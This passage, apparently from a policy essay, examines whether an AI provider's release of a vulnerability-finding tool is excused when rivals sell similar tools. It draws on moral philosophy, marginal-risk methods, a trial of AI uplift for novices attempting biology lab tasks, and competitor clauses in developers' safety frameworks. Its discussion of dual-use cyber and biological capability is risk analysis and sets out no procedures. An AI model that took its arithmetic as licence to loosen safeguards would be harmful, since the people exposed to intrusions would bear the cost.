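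The problem raised by the single machine could also arise in the AI market, where no machine is involved. This would happen in the version where the intrusions occur only if at least six companies sell the tool, if the market leader is one of our provider's nine rivals and the other eight will copy it. If our provider sells the tool, it will be either the only seller or one of ten, so its choice can't affect whether any intrusion occurs. Yet the harm isn't settled, and it might fail to occur because too few companies release the tool. Releases are certainly acts, so Nefsky's condition still gives the provider a reason to hold back. This is hard to accept, and the reply about machines doesn't help here.

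Hindriks offers a more cautious version, in which people have to contribute only if the chance of success is good enough and they can raise it to an appropriate extent. How good it must be depends on what is at stake. He compares searching a shopping mall for a lost teddy bear with searching it for a lost child. After a fruitless hour, the chance of success is equally small in both cases, but people may give up looking for the bear but not for the child. If too few people are willing to contribute, those who are may have a duty to recruit others.

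This improves on a bare possibility. A one-in-16,000 chance of reducing ordinary intrusions probably falls below any sensible threshold, while the same chance of averting a deadly epidemic might not. A tenth provider of the flaw-finder would then have to try to persuade the other nine before it had to stop selling its own. Kahn reports that, even when restraint has a point, Nefsky recognises only an *imperfect* duty, which people satisfy by refraining most of the time. For a company, that would mean limiting the tool rather than withholding it.

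### Acting as part of a group

A lookout for a gang of burglars is still one of the burglars even if the gang turns out not to need him. Perhaps an AI provider can likewise share in a wrong without changing its outcome.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed an account of this kind, which Nefsky summarises. People act together when each has a *participatory intention*, meaning that they intend to do their part in a joint project. Everyone who acts with that intention is an author of the result and can say "we did it", whether or not the result depended on them. The burglars clearly had this intention.

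Ten competing developers do not intend to take part in a joint project that results in the intrusions. Each wants to sell its own product, preferably instead of the other nine. The intrusions fit Kahn's definition of an aggregate harm, whose contributors have no "we" intention. Kutz's account therefore gives the tenth developer no reason to stay out of the market.

The account applies more readily to people inside a company. An engineer who trains the tool and a manager who sells it both take part in a joint project, so neither can escape responsibility for the release by pointing out that a colleague would have done the work. The account would also cover two rivals that built a tool together, or ten that agreed to campaign against any limit. A provider that keeps serving a customer after learning that he is breaking into hospitals is assisting a crime, and the existence of nine other suppliers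 is a poor excuse.

Nefsky thinks that Kutz's account fails even where people share a project. Someone in the desert asks why they should pour if their pint won't help. "Because you would be doing your part in relieving the thirst" doesn't answer them, since a useless act doesn't seem to be part of anything. If pouring counted because it expresses concern, as a defender might say, then holding up a banner with a sympathetic message would count just as well, and the person could keep the water. Similarly, a company could express concern about intrusions in an open letter and still sell the tool without limits.

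Wieland and van Oeveren hold that someone participates in a harm simply by adding to whatever causes it. This view is meant to avoid both problems, since it doesn't depend on intentions. All ten providers add to the supply of flaw-finding tools, so the tenth has a reason to stay out even if its rivals are certain to sell.

As first stated, the view also counts groups that are merely possible. Nefsky objects that this would give her a moral reason not to walk down a quiet street near her home, since if everyone in the city walked down it at once, people would die in the crush. She suggests counting only groups that might really form. This change doesn't help the tenth provider, because its group already exists.

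Nefsky's main objection rests on a case in which everybody can see that a contribution is superfluous. Three walkers in a national park meet two lost hikers who haven't eaten for days. A nearby vending machine sells granola bars at four dollars each and gives no change. To fill in the numbers, suppose that two of the walkers have already put in eight dollars, enough for two bars. If the third adds a dollar, he adds to the money that feeds the hikers and so participates in feeding them, but he had no reason to add it. Nefsky thinks that if simply adding to a total seems to matter morally in the desert case, that is because people implicitly assume that a pint might do some good.

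The example is convincing for benefits and slightly less convincing for harms. Someone who adds another drop of poison to a cup that is already lethal seems to do wrong. But he presumably wants the drinker dead, or at least doesn't mind, and that may be what people object to. A company that sells a repair tool to the public has no such aim. Simple participation is the only one of these accounts that gives the tenth provider a reason to abstain outright, and the vending machine example suggests that this reason is weak or absent.

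### Duties that a group's members share

It may be better to start with what the ten providers owe as a group than with what each owes separately. If together they could easily prevent most of the intrusions, it is natural to say that as a group they ought to, and to work out from that what each provider owes.

In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson calls this way of thinking the activist's perspective. Activists believe that "we" can solve a problem together without unacceptable sacrifice, and that we therefore have an obligation to solve it. They think this gives each of us some obligation to help, at least when success is likely enough. Björnsson notes that Elizabeth Cripps, in a book on climate obligations, also assigns important duties to groups that aren't organised agents.

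On a widely held view, only moral agents can have obligations, and a group such as "all affluent people" or "all AI developers" isn't an agent because it has no mind, no plan and no way of deciding anything. Björnsson replies that it is enough for the group's members to be agents. On his account, a person has an obligation to do something if it is morally important and if caring as much as morality can demand would ensure, in the normal way, that the person did it. Several people can likewise have an obligation to bring something about if it is morally important and would result, in the normal way, from each of them caring that much. They don't need to form an organisation first. He remarks that some bad events, such as a gradual loss of trust, result from several people's failures to care.

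This fits the ten providers fairly well. If each cared enough about the victims of intrusions, they would probably find a common way to restrict the tool. If none cares enough, the rise in intrusions comes from the carelessness of all ten, although no single company's carelessness made much difference. Björnsson aims only to show that the activist's perspective makes sense, not that it is correct. He also leaves open what the tenth provider must do when its rivals don't care. On his account, each provider must help solve the problem if success is likely enough, but that need not mean giving up the product.

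Kahn's account is more definite. She asks which rules people living under them could not reasonably reject, and she assumes that some people will break whatever rules a society adopts.

A rule against every kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm would fail this test because it would forbid far too much. For example, no affluent person could rent a home in a working-class district. Parfit's proposal is much less demanding, since he puts the duty on the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by acting differently.

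Kahn tests that proposal on a lake into which people release three chemicals, each harmless alone. Twenty people release the first, thirty the second and forty the third. Any mixture of all three gives off a gas, which kills six people. On Parfit's principle, only the twenty who released the first chemical did wrong. Kahn thinks this is unfair to the twenty, since the other seventy are related to the deaths in much the same way. The principle is also fragile, because if even one of the twenty releases the chemical anyway, the six people die. She prefers a rule that everyone whose act might help cause the harm should refrain, with exemptions for people in need. This rule requires more restraint than necessary, but in many cases it still works when some people disobey.

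Both rules have problems in the case of the ten providers. If all ten sell the tool and six sellers are enough to cause the harm, five have to stop, but Parfit's principle doesn't identify which five, and there are 252 possible choices. Kahn's rule avoids this problem by applying to all ten, but it loses its main advantage when the harm saturates. If five providers follow the rule and withdraw, the other five still enable about 969 intrusions a year, only 3% fewer than before, and nine would have to withdraw to halve the total.

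Voluntary restraint is therefore a poor remedy for this kind of harm, which strengthens the case for the duty Kahn considers more important, the duty to *collectivise*. People with this duty must work with others to create or reform an institution that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly. They can't list in advance everything this will require, because it depends on what others do. It may mean supporting a party, putting pressure on a government or founding an organisation.

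Kahn thinks governments have several advantages over individual conscience. They can divide the burden more fairly, and more people will obey a law than an informal norm, partly because each expects others to obey it too. Governments can also settle which of several possible rules everyone should follow, which matters a great deal in software. If one provider vets its customers, another limits how many programs they may scan, and a third only delays its release, an intruder will look for whichever product he can still use.

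Organising takes years, and a company could campaign for a law while selling to anyone in the meantime. Kahn therefore adds an interim duty of restraint. It applies when serious harm is imminent but whether it will happen is still unsettled, organising would take too long, and restraint of this kind could help to prevent the harm. Once a fair and effective institution exists, people need only obey it and check that it does its job.

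Kahn doesn't settle how demanding the duty to organise is, or whether it falls on contributors, on those who benefit or on everyone. She also acknowledges that governments often fail, sometimes because a problem crosses borders and sometimes because of vested interests. She replies that governments depend on people to establish and maintain them, so their failures give people more reason to organise. This reply suits ten companies better than millions of drivers, because ten companies can all meet.

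The tenth provider's duty to organise applies immediately. Its duty of restraint doesn't apply while its nine rivals are certain to continue, because restraint couldn't help. If several of them are wavering, the company should hold back until the ten have agreed on a rule or a government has imposed one.

### What if everyone did it?

Many people would make a simpler case against the tenth provider, which is that if everyone released such a tool, there would be 1,000 intrusions.

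Taken literally, the question "What if everyone did that?" would rule out some harmless acts. In Kahn's example, thousands of people exploring a wilderness on foot would destroy it, but a walker who knows that the others will stay away does no harm. The question works better when applied to policies. Suppose the wilderness can recover from 100 walkers a year and 1,000 people want to go. If everyone adopted the policy "go whenever you like", they would ruin it, but "go once every ten years" would protect it and still let each person go. "Never go" would also protect it, but would needlessly give up 100 harmless walks a year.

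So the question supports a fair share rather than complete abstention. Each provider should ask which way of offering the tool would keep the total harm tolerable if all ten adopted it. Unrestricted sale fails that test. Selling only to vetted security teams might pass, and so might selling a version that finds flaws but can't exploit them. Withholding is necessary only if no limited release passes, which could happen with a capability so dangerous that even ten careful releases would create an unacceptable total risk.

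The test doesn't explain why a provider should keep to its share when others ignore theirs. Asker describes a common answer, which she associates with the philosopher Garrett Cullity, that people share an obligation to prevent the harm and it is unfair for some not to do their part while others do. This answer works when rivals are holding back, but when the other nine providers are selling freely, the tenth isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint.

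Liam Murphy, as Hindriks summarizes him, holds that people should do exactly their fair share whether or not others comply. On this view, the tenth provider would have to offer the limited version even if every rival sold the full one. Hindriks objects that such views can require people to contribute when success is impossible. That objection is strong in the saturated market, because intruders would buy from the other nine providers and the tenth would lose customers without protecting anybody. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong also deny that an appeal to fair shares establishes a duty to give up joyguzzling.

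Fairness matters most in a situation that calculations of expected difference miss. Suppose again that the harm requires six sellers. Six companies give up sales to prevent it, and three sell. A newcomer who becomes the fourth seller causes no intrusions. But it can sell harmlessly only because the six have stayed out, and if two of them reasoned as it did, the harm would occur. The six have a legitimate complaint, which the newcomer could answer by accepting the same limits as everyone else or by agreeing with the others on who may sell.

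The table applies the five accounts to a provider whose own release would make almost no difference. One of the two middle columns covers a market in which the other nine providers are certain to sell, and the other covers a market in which some are holding back or may still do so.

| Account | Nine rivals certain to sell | Some rivals holding back or undecided | Abstain or reduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
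| No individual duty | May release, but should press for a binding rule | The same | Neither |
| Helping | No reason to hold back | A reason to hold back, of uncertain weight | Reduce |
| Participation | No duty if it takes a joint project; a reason to stay out if merely adding to the total is enough | The same | Neither on Kutz's version; abstain on the simpler one |
| Shared duties | Organise a common rule | Organise, and hold back in the meantime | Hold back at first, then whatever the rule requires |
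| Fair share | No unfairness in releasing, on Cullity's view; a limited release, on Murphy's | Accept the same limits as the others | Reduce, unless no limited version is safe enough |

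## Measuring what one provider adds when others offer the same

In the saturated market, the tenth provider's tool plays a part in 100 intrusions a year, but 99 of those would happen anyway with a rival's product. Such a company will probably argue that if it doesn't sell the tool, somebody else will. Moral philosophers have debated whether that excuses the sale, and AI researchers have begun to work out how to test whether it is true.

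### The scientist with a ready substitute

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines the excuse in its title. One of his examples is a scientist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but he believes that someone else will do it if he refuses, so his refusal would protect no one.

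Glover's paper is better known for attacking a different excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to count. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells his example, in which bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each eats one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they are hungry again but have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates, too little for any villager to miss. The plates end up as empty as before. Glover proposes a principle of divisibility, which counts a share of harm too small to notice as a fraction instead of as nothing. Each bandit has still eaten 100 beans, so he has done about one lunch's worth of harm.

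The principle doesn't help against the scientist's excuse. Suppose an extra bandit waits outside the village and will go in if another stays away. A bandit who stays away then saves no beans, so there is no fraction to count.

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls it *pre-emption* when, if one person doesn't act, another will do something similar with equivalent consequences. The act may have a large effect, and it makes no difference only because someone else would otherwise have acted.

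Venkatesh takes his example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man named George can have a job in chemical warfare research, and if he declines, another scientist will do equivalent work. Kagan's reply about the chickens fails here because it relies on a chance of triggering something that would not otherwise have happened. The research goes ahead once anyone takes the job, so George certainly triggers it by accepting. But it was certain to go ahead anyway, so the expected difference is zero. Venkatesh concludes that even if Kagan is right about tiny contributions, his answer doesn't apply to pre-empted ones.

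In practice, George can't be sure that anyone would replace him if he refused the job. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that someone would. If the substitute would do as much damage as George, accepting the job adds a tenth of its total harm in expectation. But Venkatesh notes that the substitute might pursue more dangerous research than George would. If the substitute would do 11% more damage, George's acceptance barely changes the expected harm. If the substitute would do 20% more, George reduces the expected harm by taking the job.

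AI companies can use the same arithmetic to argue that a careful developer should stay in the market so that careless ones don't take its customers. They could be right. If the tenth provider withdrew and its 99 replaceable intrusions moved to laxer rivals whose tools made each intruder 5% more productive, the total would rise by about 4 intrusions. But the argument depends on the company's rivals being laxer and its users moving to them, and the company has an interest in claiming both.

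Pre-emption is also often partial. Venkatesh gives the example of a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy permits to emit greenhouse gas. When a household cuts its emissions, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones and emit more. Some emissions need no permit, so cutting a tonne still lowers the total, but probably by less than a tonne. Broome puts the expected harm of a drive in a large car at about one dollar. If skipping the drive would lead other people to emit 40% as much as it would have, the drive adds only about 60 cents of expected harm.

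The *replaceability* of a contribution is the proportion of it that others would replace. A provider that excuses itself because others offer the same can estimate this proportion. What the provider adds is the harm done with its product multiplied by the share that nobody would replace. For the tenth provider, that is 100 intrusions a year × 0.01, or one intrusion a year.

### Reasons to distrust the excuse

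Some people reject the excuse that others would offer the same thing, even where rivals could replace almost all of what a provider withheld. Lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) describe a fairness-based reply to Glover. Glover assumes that only an act's effect on others matters, while his critic thinks that unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Like Cullity's view, this objection is strongest when some rivals are holding back.

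Another worry, described in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is that people who accept the argument might rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. According to the notes, Glover's paper proposes keeping the idea "esoteric", so that only a few specialists understand it. AI companies can't do this, because they publish their safety policies and read each other's. Several of these policies already let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

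The law doesn't always excuse a company because others would have caused the same harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) gives the example of a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the other four didn't protect him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Otherwise, five negligent companies could cause a death and none would be held responsible. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face liability on similar grounds, though they don't offer a full legal analysis.

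These objections concern whether a company deserves blame or owes compensation. A company deciding whether to withhold a tool also needs to know how much harm withholding would prevent, which depends partly on whether others would supply the same tool. Venkatesh points out that pre-emption is widespread in market economies. A clothing manufacturer that pays its workers properly may lose its orders to one that doesn't, so the same injustice continues under another employer. He suspects that the remedy will be political and collective, which agrees with Kahn's case for organising.

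### The marginal-risk framework

AI researchers ask the factual question in terms of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, gives an influential six-step method for estimating it. The paper assesses open-weight models, but most of the steps work equally well for a hosted tool.

An assessor first identifies the threat by stating who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what method. A lone hacker and a government's intelligence agency would use a model that finds software flaws differently, and the agency may already have a better tool.

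The second step is to describe the risk that exists without the model. Intruders have long used fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and free tools such as Metasploit, which testers also use to probe systems. The third step is to describe existing defences. Companies arrange their protections in layers, so that a flaw in one layer doesn't open the whole system, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.

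The assessor waits until the fourth step to look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond all this. A model adds very little if it repeats what is on Wikipedia or writes fraudulent emails that existing filters would catch. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps by using the same model. The last is to write down the uncertainties and assumptions behind the result.

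Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated detection of software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this, though dark-web sellers advertised tools that might have used them. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open models made this much easier for non-experts, could be trained to depict a specific person, and could run on an ordinary phone.

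They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They say this doesn't make those studies wrong. An incomplete study doesn't establish whether a model adds risk or is safe.

Their low estimate for flaw-finding describes the models of early 2024. It depends on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic and OpenAI now report models that find hundreds or thousands of previously unknown flaws, so anyone using the framework in late 2026 has to redo the fourth and fifth steps.

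### Which world to compare with

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, so an assessor can change the result by choosing a different one. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. European transport regulators have a related rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But using a competitor as the baseline is unusual. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because more passengers had died on another airline.

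In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen group the possible baselines into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied.

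The two comparisons give very different results for the tenth provider. Its product would enable 500 intrusions a year if no such tool existed, as the first provider's did, but it adds only about one when nine rivals already offer the same thing. The company could truthfully publish either number.

The pre-AI figure doesn't account for users switching to another provider. If all ten providers reported their risk this way, their figures would add up to 5,000 intrusions, though only 1,000 occur. A provider that relied on this figure would greatly overestimate how many intrusions it could prevent by withdrawing. The baseline also becomes harder to observe as fewer people work without AI.

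The post-AI figure leaves out how small increases accumulate across releases. Suppose companies accept any release that raises the number of intrusions by less than 5%, and each of twenty successive models raises it by 4%. Every release passes, but after the twentieth, intrusions have risen from 1,000 to about 2,190 a year. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, as do Bengio and colleagues. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that the absolute risk can rise undetected because developers use different baselines.

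A company can improve its own post-AI figure by releasing a dangerous product, because its next model will then seem to add less risk. An assessor can prevent this by leaving the company's own products out of the baseline.

The post-AI figure is the right one for estimating what a single provider's withdrawal would achieve, provided that the same people can use rivals' models. The pre-AI figure better shows how much the whole industry has changed the risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Publishing both figures would take a company little effort, and readers could see whether a small figure meant that the capability was harmless or that rivals already offered it.

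### A trial with 153 novices

Most evidence on uplift comes from written tests of the models themselves. A model may answer an expert's questions about virology very well and still be of little use to a beginner doing lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners directly in what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

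The trial enrolled 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in the first group had the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked, which served as a pre-AI baseline. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

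Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no laboratory instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

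The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger proportion of the AI group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the success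 rate or more than doubled it, though the model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped.

The main result does not rule out that AI made a difference. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result does count against the fear that mid-2025 models would let most novices do such work, since nearly 95% of those who had the models failed.

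It is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the study, and nothing released since then was included. The reasons for the failures suggest which ones better models could fix. In the DNA task, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct these, and Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems have since reduced such errors. Participants also struggled with manual skills and with judging by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a model that knows more biology won't automatically be better at showing someone how to hold a flask. The participants were also inexpert users of the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although heavier users did no better at growing cells.

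Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer can estimate the worst case by having specialists try to draw the most dangerous performance out of a model, as OpenAI did before it released its gpt-oss models. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so finishing its tasks would not have shown that anyone could carry out a whole project. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers set up, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

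Even a precise version of this trial would not show how much the tenth provider adds. Participants with AI could switch freely between three companies' models, so the comparison measures what all three added together. Measuring what one company adds would take another group with access to only the other two, and the difference between the groups would be tiny. To distinguish reliably between completion rates of 5% and 6%, researchers would need roughly 8,000 people in each group. A provider will therefore have to infer its own contribution from indirect evidence, such as where its banned users go next.

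To estimate the number of victims from an uplift factor, an assessor also has to know how many people will try and how often they would succeed without help. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and doubles the number of people who try, there will be 2.8 times as many successes. The trial's participants were paid volunteers, so it couldn't measure whether AI would lead more people to try.

### Benefits are replaceable too

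The calculations so far include only harm. In the fuller version of the example, the first provider's tool enables 500 intrusions a year and lets defenders prevent 300. Suppose the tool is ready now and a rival will release an equivalent one in four months, which the same people will use in the same way.

If the provider waits for the rival, it avoids enabling four months of intrusions, which is 500 × 4/12, or about 167. It also gives up four months of prevented intrusions, which is 300 × 4/12, or 100. If an intrusion enabled matters as much as an intrusion prevented, waiting is better than releasing by about 67 intrusions. Without a rival, withholding the tool for a year would have been better by 200, so the rival reduces the benefit of withholding by two-thirds.

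The release still does more harm than good once the rival is counted, because the rival replaces the benefit as well as the harm. A company that says other tools would enable the same intrusions anyway usually has to accept that they would also enable the same repairs. If it multiplies the 500 intrusions by 0.01 but leaves the 300 preventions unchanged, its release seems to do sixty times as much good as harm. Multiplying both by 0.01 gives 5 intrusions and 3 preventions.

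When other providers offer the same tool, one provider's release adds less harm and less benefit. This changes the decision on whether to release it only if the harm and the benefit shrink by different proportions. The table shows the yearly effect of releasing the tool in four situations.

| What rivals would replace | Intrusions added | Intrusions prevented | Net effect of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
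| Nothing | 500 | 300 | 200 more intrusions |
| 90% of the harm and 90% of the benefit | 50 | 30 | 20 more |
| 90% of the harm and 50% of the benefit | 50 | 150 | 100 fewer |
| 50% of the harm and 90% of the benefit | 250 | 30 | 220 more |

The third situation could arise if intruders will use any tool they find, while hospitals will use only a supplier that meets their privacy rules and has staff to help them. The fourth could arise if defenders already have good products but intruders are waiting for one that doesn't check who they are. With these figures, releasing does more good than harm only if the unreplaced share of the harm is less than 60% of the unreplaced share of the benefit. A provider should therefore ask separately what its intruders and its defenders would use instead.

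The provider can also create the difference deliberately by supplying only defenders during the four months before the rival's release. If its vetting worked perfectly, it would avoid the 167 intrusions and keep the 100 preventions. Real vetting is imperfect, but it could still do better than either an open release or a complete delay.

The delay calculation also assumes that the rival's release date is fixed. Perhaps the rival is watching the market and would release in four months if our provider went first, but in eight if it did not. Waiting for the rival would then avoid 333 intrusions and forgo 200 preventions. A company whose early release leads others to release sooner is responsible for more than its own four months.

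If the provider withdraws, it loses all its income from the tool, even though rivals would still supply most of the benefit. When 500 and 300 have become 5 and 3, that income can easily outweigh the two intrusions at stake. Venkatesh describes the same difficulty with emissions. Once pre-emption has reduced the good that one person can do by cutting back, the personal sacrifice may be enough to justify continuing to emit, even when it would be best for everybody to cut back.

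### How these estimates go wrong

When replaceability is high, a small error in estimating it makes a large difference to how much a provider appears to add. At 99%, the tenth provider adds one of every 100 intrusions involving its tool. At 95% it adds five, and at 90% it adds ten. A company would need very good information about its rivals to know which percentage is right.

A company seldom has good information about a competitor's model and safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and published test scores, which can be exaggerated or based on methods that aren't comparable. It can therefore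 overestimate how much the rival's model would help an intruder. It can also underestimate the rival's safeguards, because companies keep some of them confidential and outsiders can't detect them all by using the model.

A provider that knows what other products are available can still misjudge which ones people will use. An intruder may not know that a more permissive tool exists, or may find it hard to switch, particularly from a hosted service to an open-weight model that he would have to run on his own hardware. In either case, a well-known company that loosens its safeguards adds more harm than it would estimate from the available products alone.

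Two tools can also be more dangerous together than separately. One might be good at finding flaws and the other at writing the code to exploit them. When an intruder can use both, the second provider adds harm that the first provider's tool could not have enabled alone.

Harm from accidents needs a separate estimate. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who rely on it. Some of those people would have faced the same risk anyway, because they would have used a rival's equally bad chatbot. But a popular new product also attracts many people who would not have used a chatbot at all, and the harm to them is additional.

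The people making these estimates usually work for the company that wants to release the product. Williams and colleagues expect bias to make companies overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others, and competition to make this worse. An outside reviewer and a record of past predictions would help. If a company said in March that a rival would match its tool by July, somebody should check in August whether the rival did.

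The most troublesome error is to treat rivals' expected releases as if they had already happened. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the concept of marginal risk has become a way to justify unacceptable risks. A commenter disputes the post's arithmetic but agrees that such calculations ignore the chance that developers could coordinate. If each of ten companies releases because it expects the other nine to, all ten predictions come true, though none might have released if it had expected the others to wait. A rival product already on sale is good evidence that a company's own product is replaceable, but a forecast that rivals will soon sell one is weaker evidence, especially if they are making the same forecast about the company.

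## Keeping many small additions within a total limit

If ten companies each release a tool because they expect the other nine to, each can truthfully report that it added very little. Limiting how much each company may add won't necessarily keep the total low. If all ten adopted a rule against releasing any tool that would add more than 20 intrusions a year, the limit would seem cautious, because it is only 2% of the 1,000 intrusions at stake. Whether it kept the total low would depend on how the harms from the tools combined and which companies followed the rule.

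### A limit on each addition

In the case where the harm saturates, each provider that releases the tool adds half as many intrusions as the one before. The first adds 500, and the next four add 250, 125, about 63 and about 31. The rule forbids all five of these releases. If every company obeys, none releases the tool, because each would be the first. But once five companies have broken the rule and enabled about 969 intrusions, the other five can release the tool without breaking it, because they would add only about 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first release were an open-weight model that already served nearly every intruder, the other nine companies could release the tool within the rule after that single breach.

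A rule that limits the harm from each release separately doesn't limit the total. For example, if a full release would add 100 intrusions, which is over the limit, a provider can split it into five updates that each add 20. If all ten providers do this, they add 1,000 intrusions without breaking the rule.

With a threshold at six sellers, the rule works well if the companies decide one at a time and can see what the others have done. The first five add nothing and the sixth would add all 1,000 intrusions, so the sixth has to withhold the capability. If they decide simultaneously, each has to rely on a forecast. A company that thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of releasing expects to add about 7 intrusions, which the rule allows, so if all ten make that forecast, they all release.

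A percentage limit has a similar weakness. Suppose each developer may raise the total risk by 1% a month. One developer alone would raise it by about 13% in a year and would need almost six years to double it. Ten developers, each adding 1% to whatever the total has become, would double it in seven months and multiply it by about 3.3 in a year.

### What companies wrote about their rivals

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will apply. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with these frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

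Anthropic's provision began in 2023 as a narrow exception. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that the risk it added would be small. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest in persuading the US government to act.

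OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable ones, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

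In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the option of weaker security for a model no more capable than public models that have weaker security.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that two equally dangerous models on the market would both fall short of that level, since either could replace the other. Microsoft and Amazon wrote that they would consider what a model added to existing tools, which could include rivals' models.

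Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI's latest version in the collection Zhu (2026) assembled for *Silent Revision* is still the one from April 2025, which contains the clause. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and issued four more versions by July. The previous policy committed the company to pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had adequate security. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay development as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This made the comparison with rivals, previously an exception to Anthropic's promises, a condition of one of its main ones. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April 2026.

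### The argument for relaxing safeguards

A serious argument supports these clauses. In a saturated market, a tenth provider's strict safeguards prevent only about one intrusion a year. They still cost money, take time and block some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it needed help with a break-in to its own systems. A company could reasonably prefer to spend the money on something that prevents more harm.

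The argument is strongest for protection against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a closed model's weights if anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit this comparison for security measures. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code also permits it for safety measures, which concern what the model does for its users.

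Before relying on such a clause, a company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If it is 80% confident of each, given the ones before, it is only 51% confident that all three are true. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would check these conditions or handle the difficulties of doing so.

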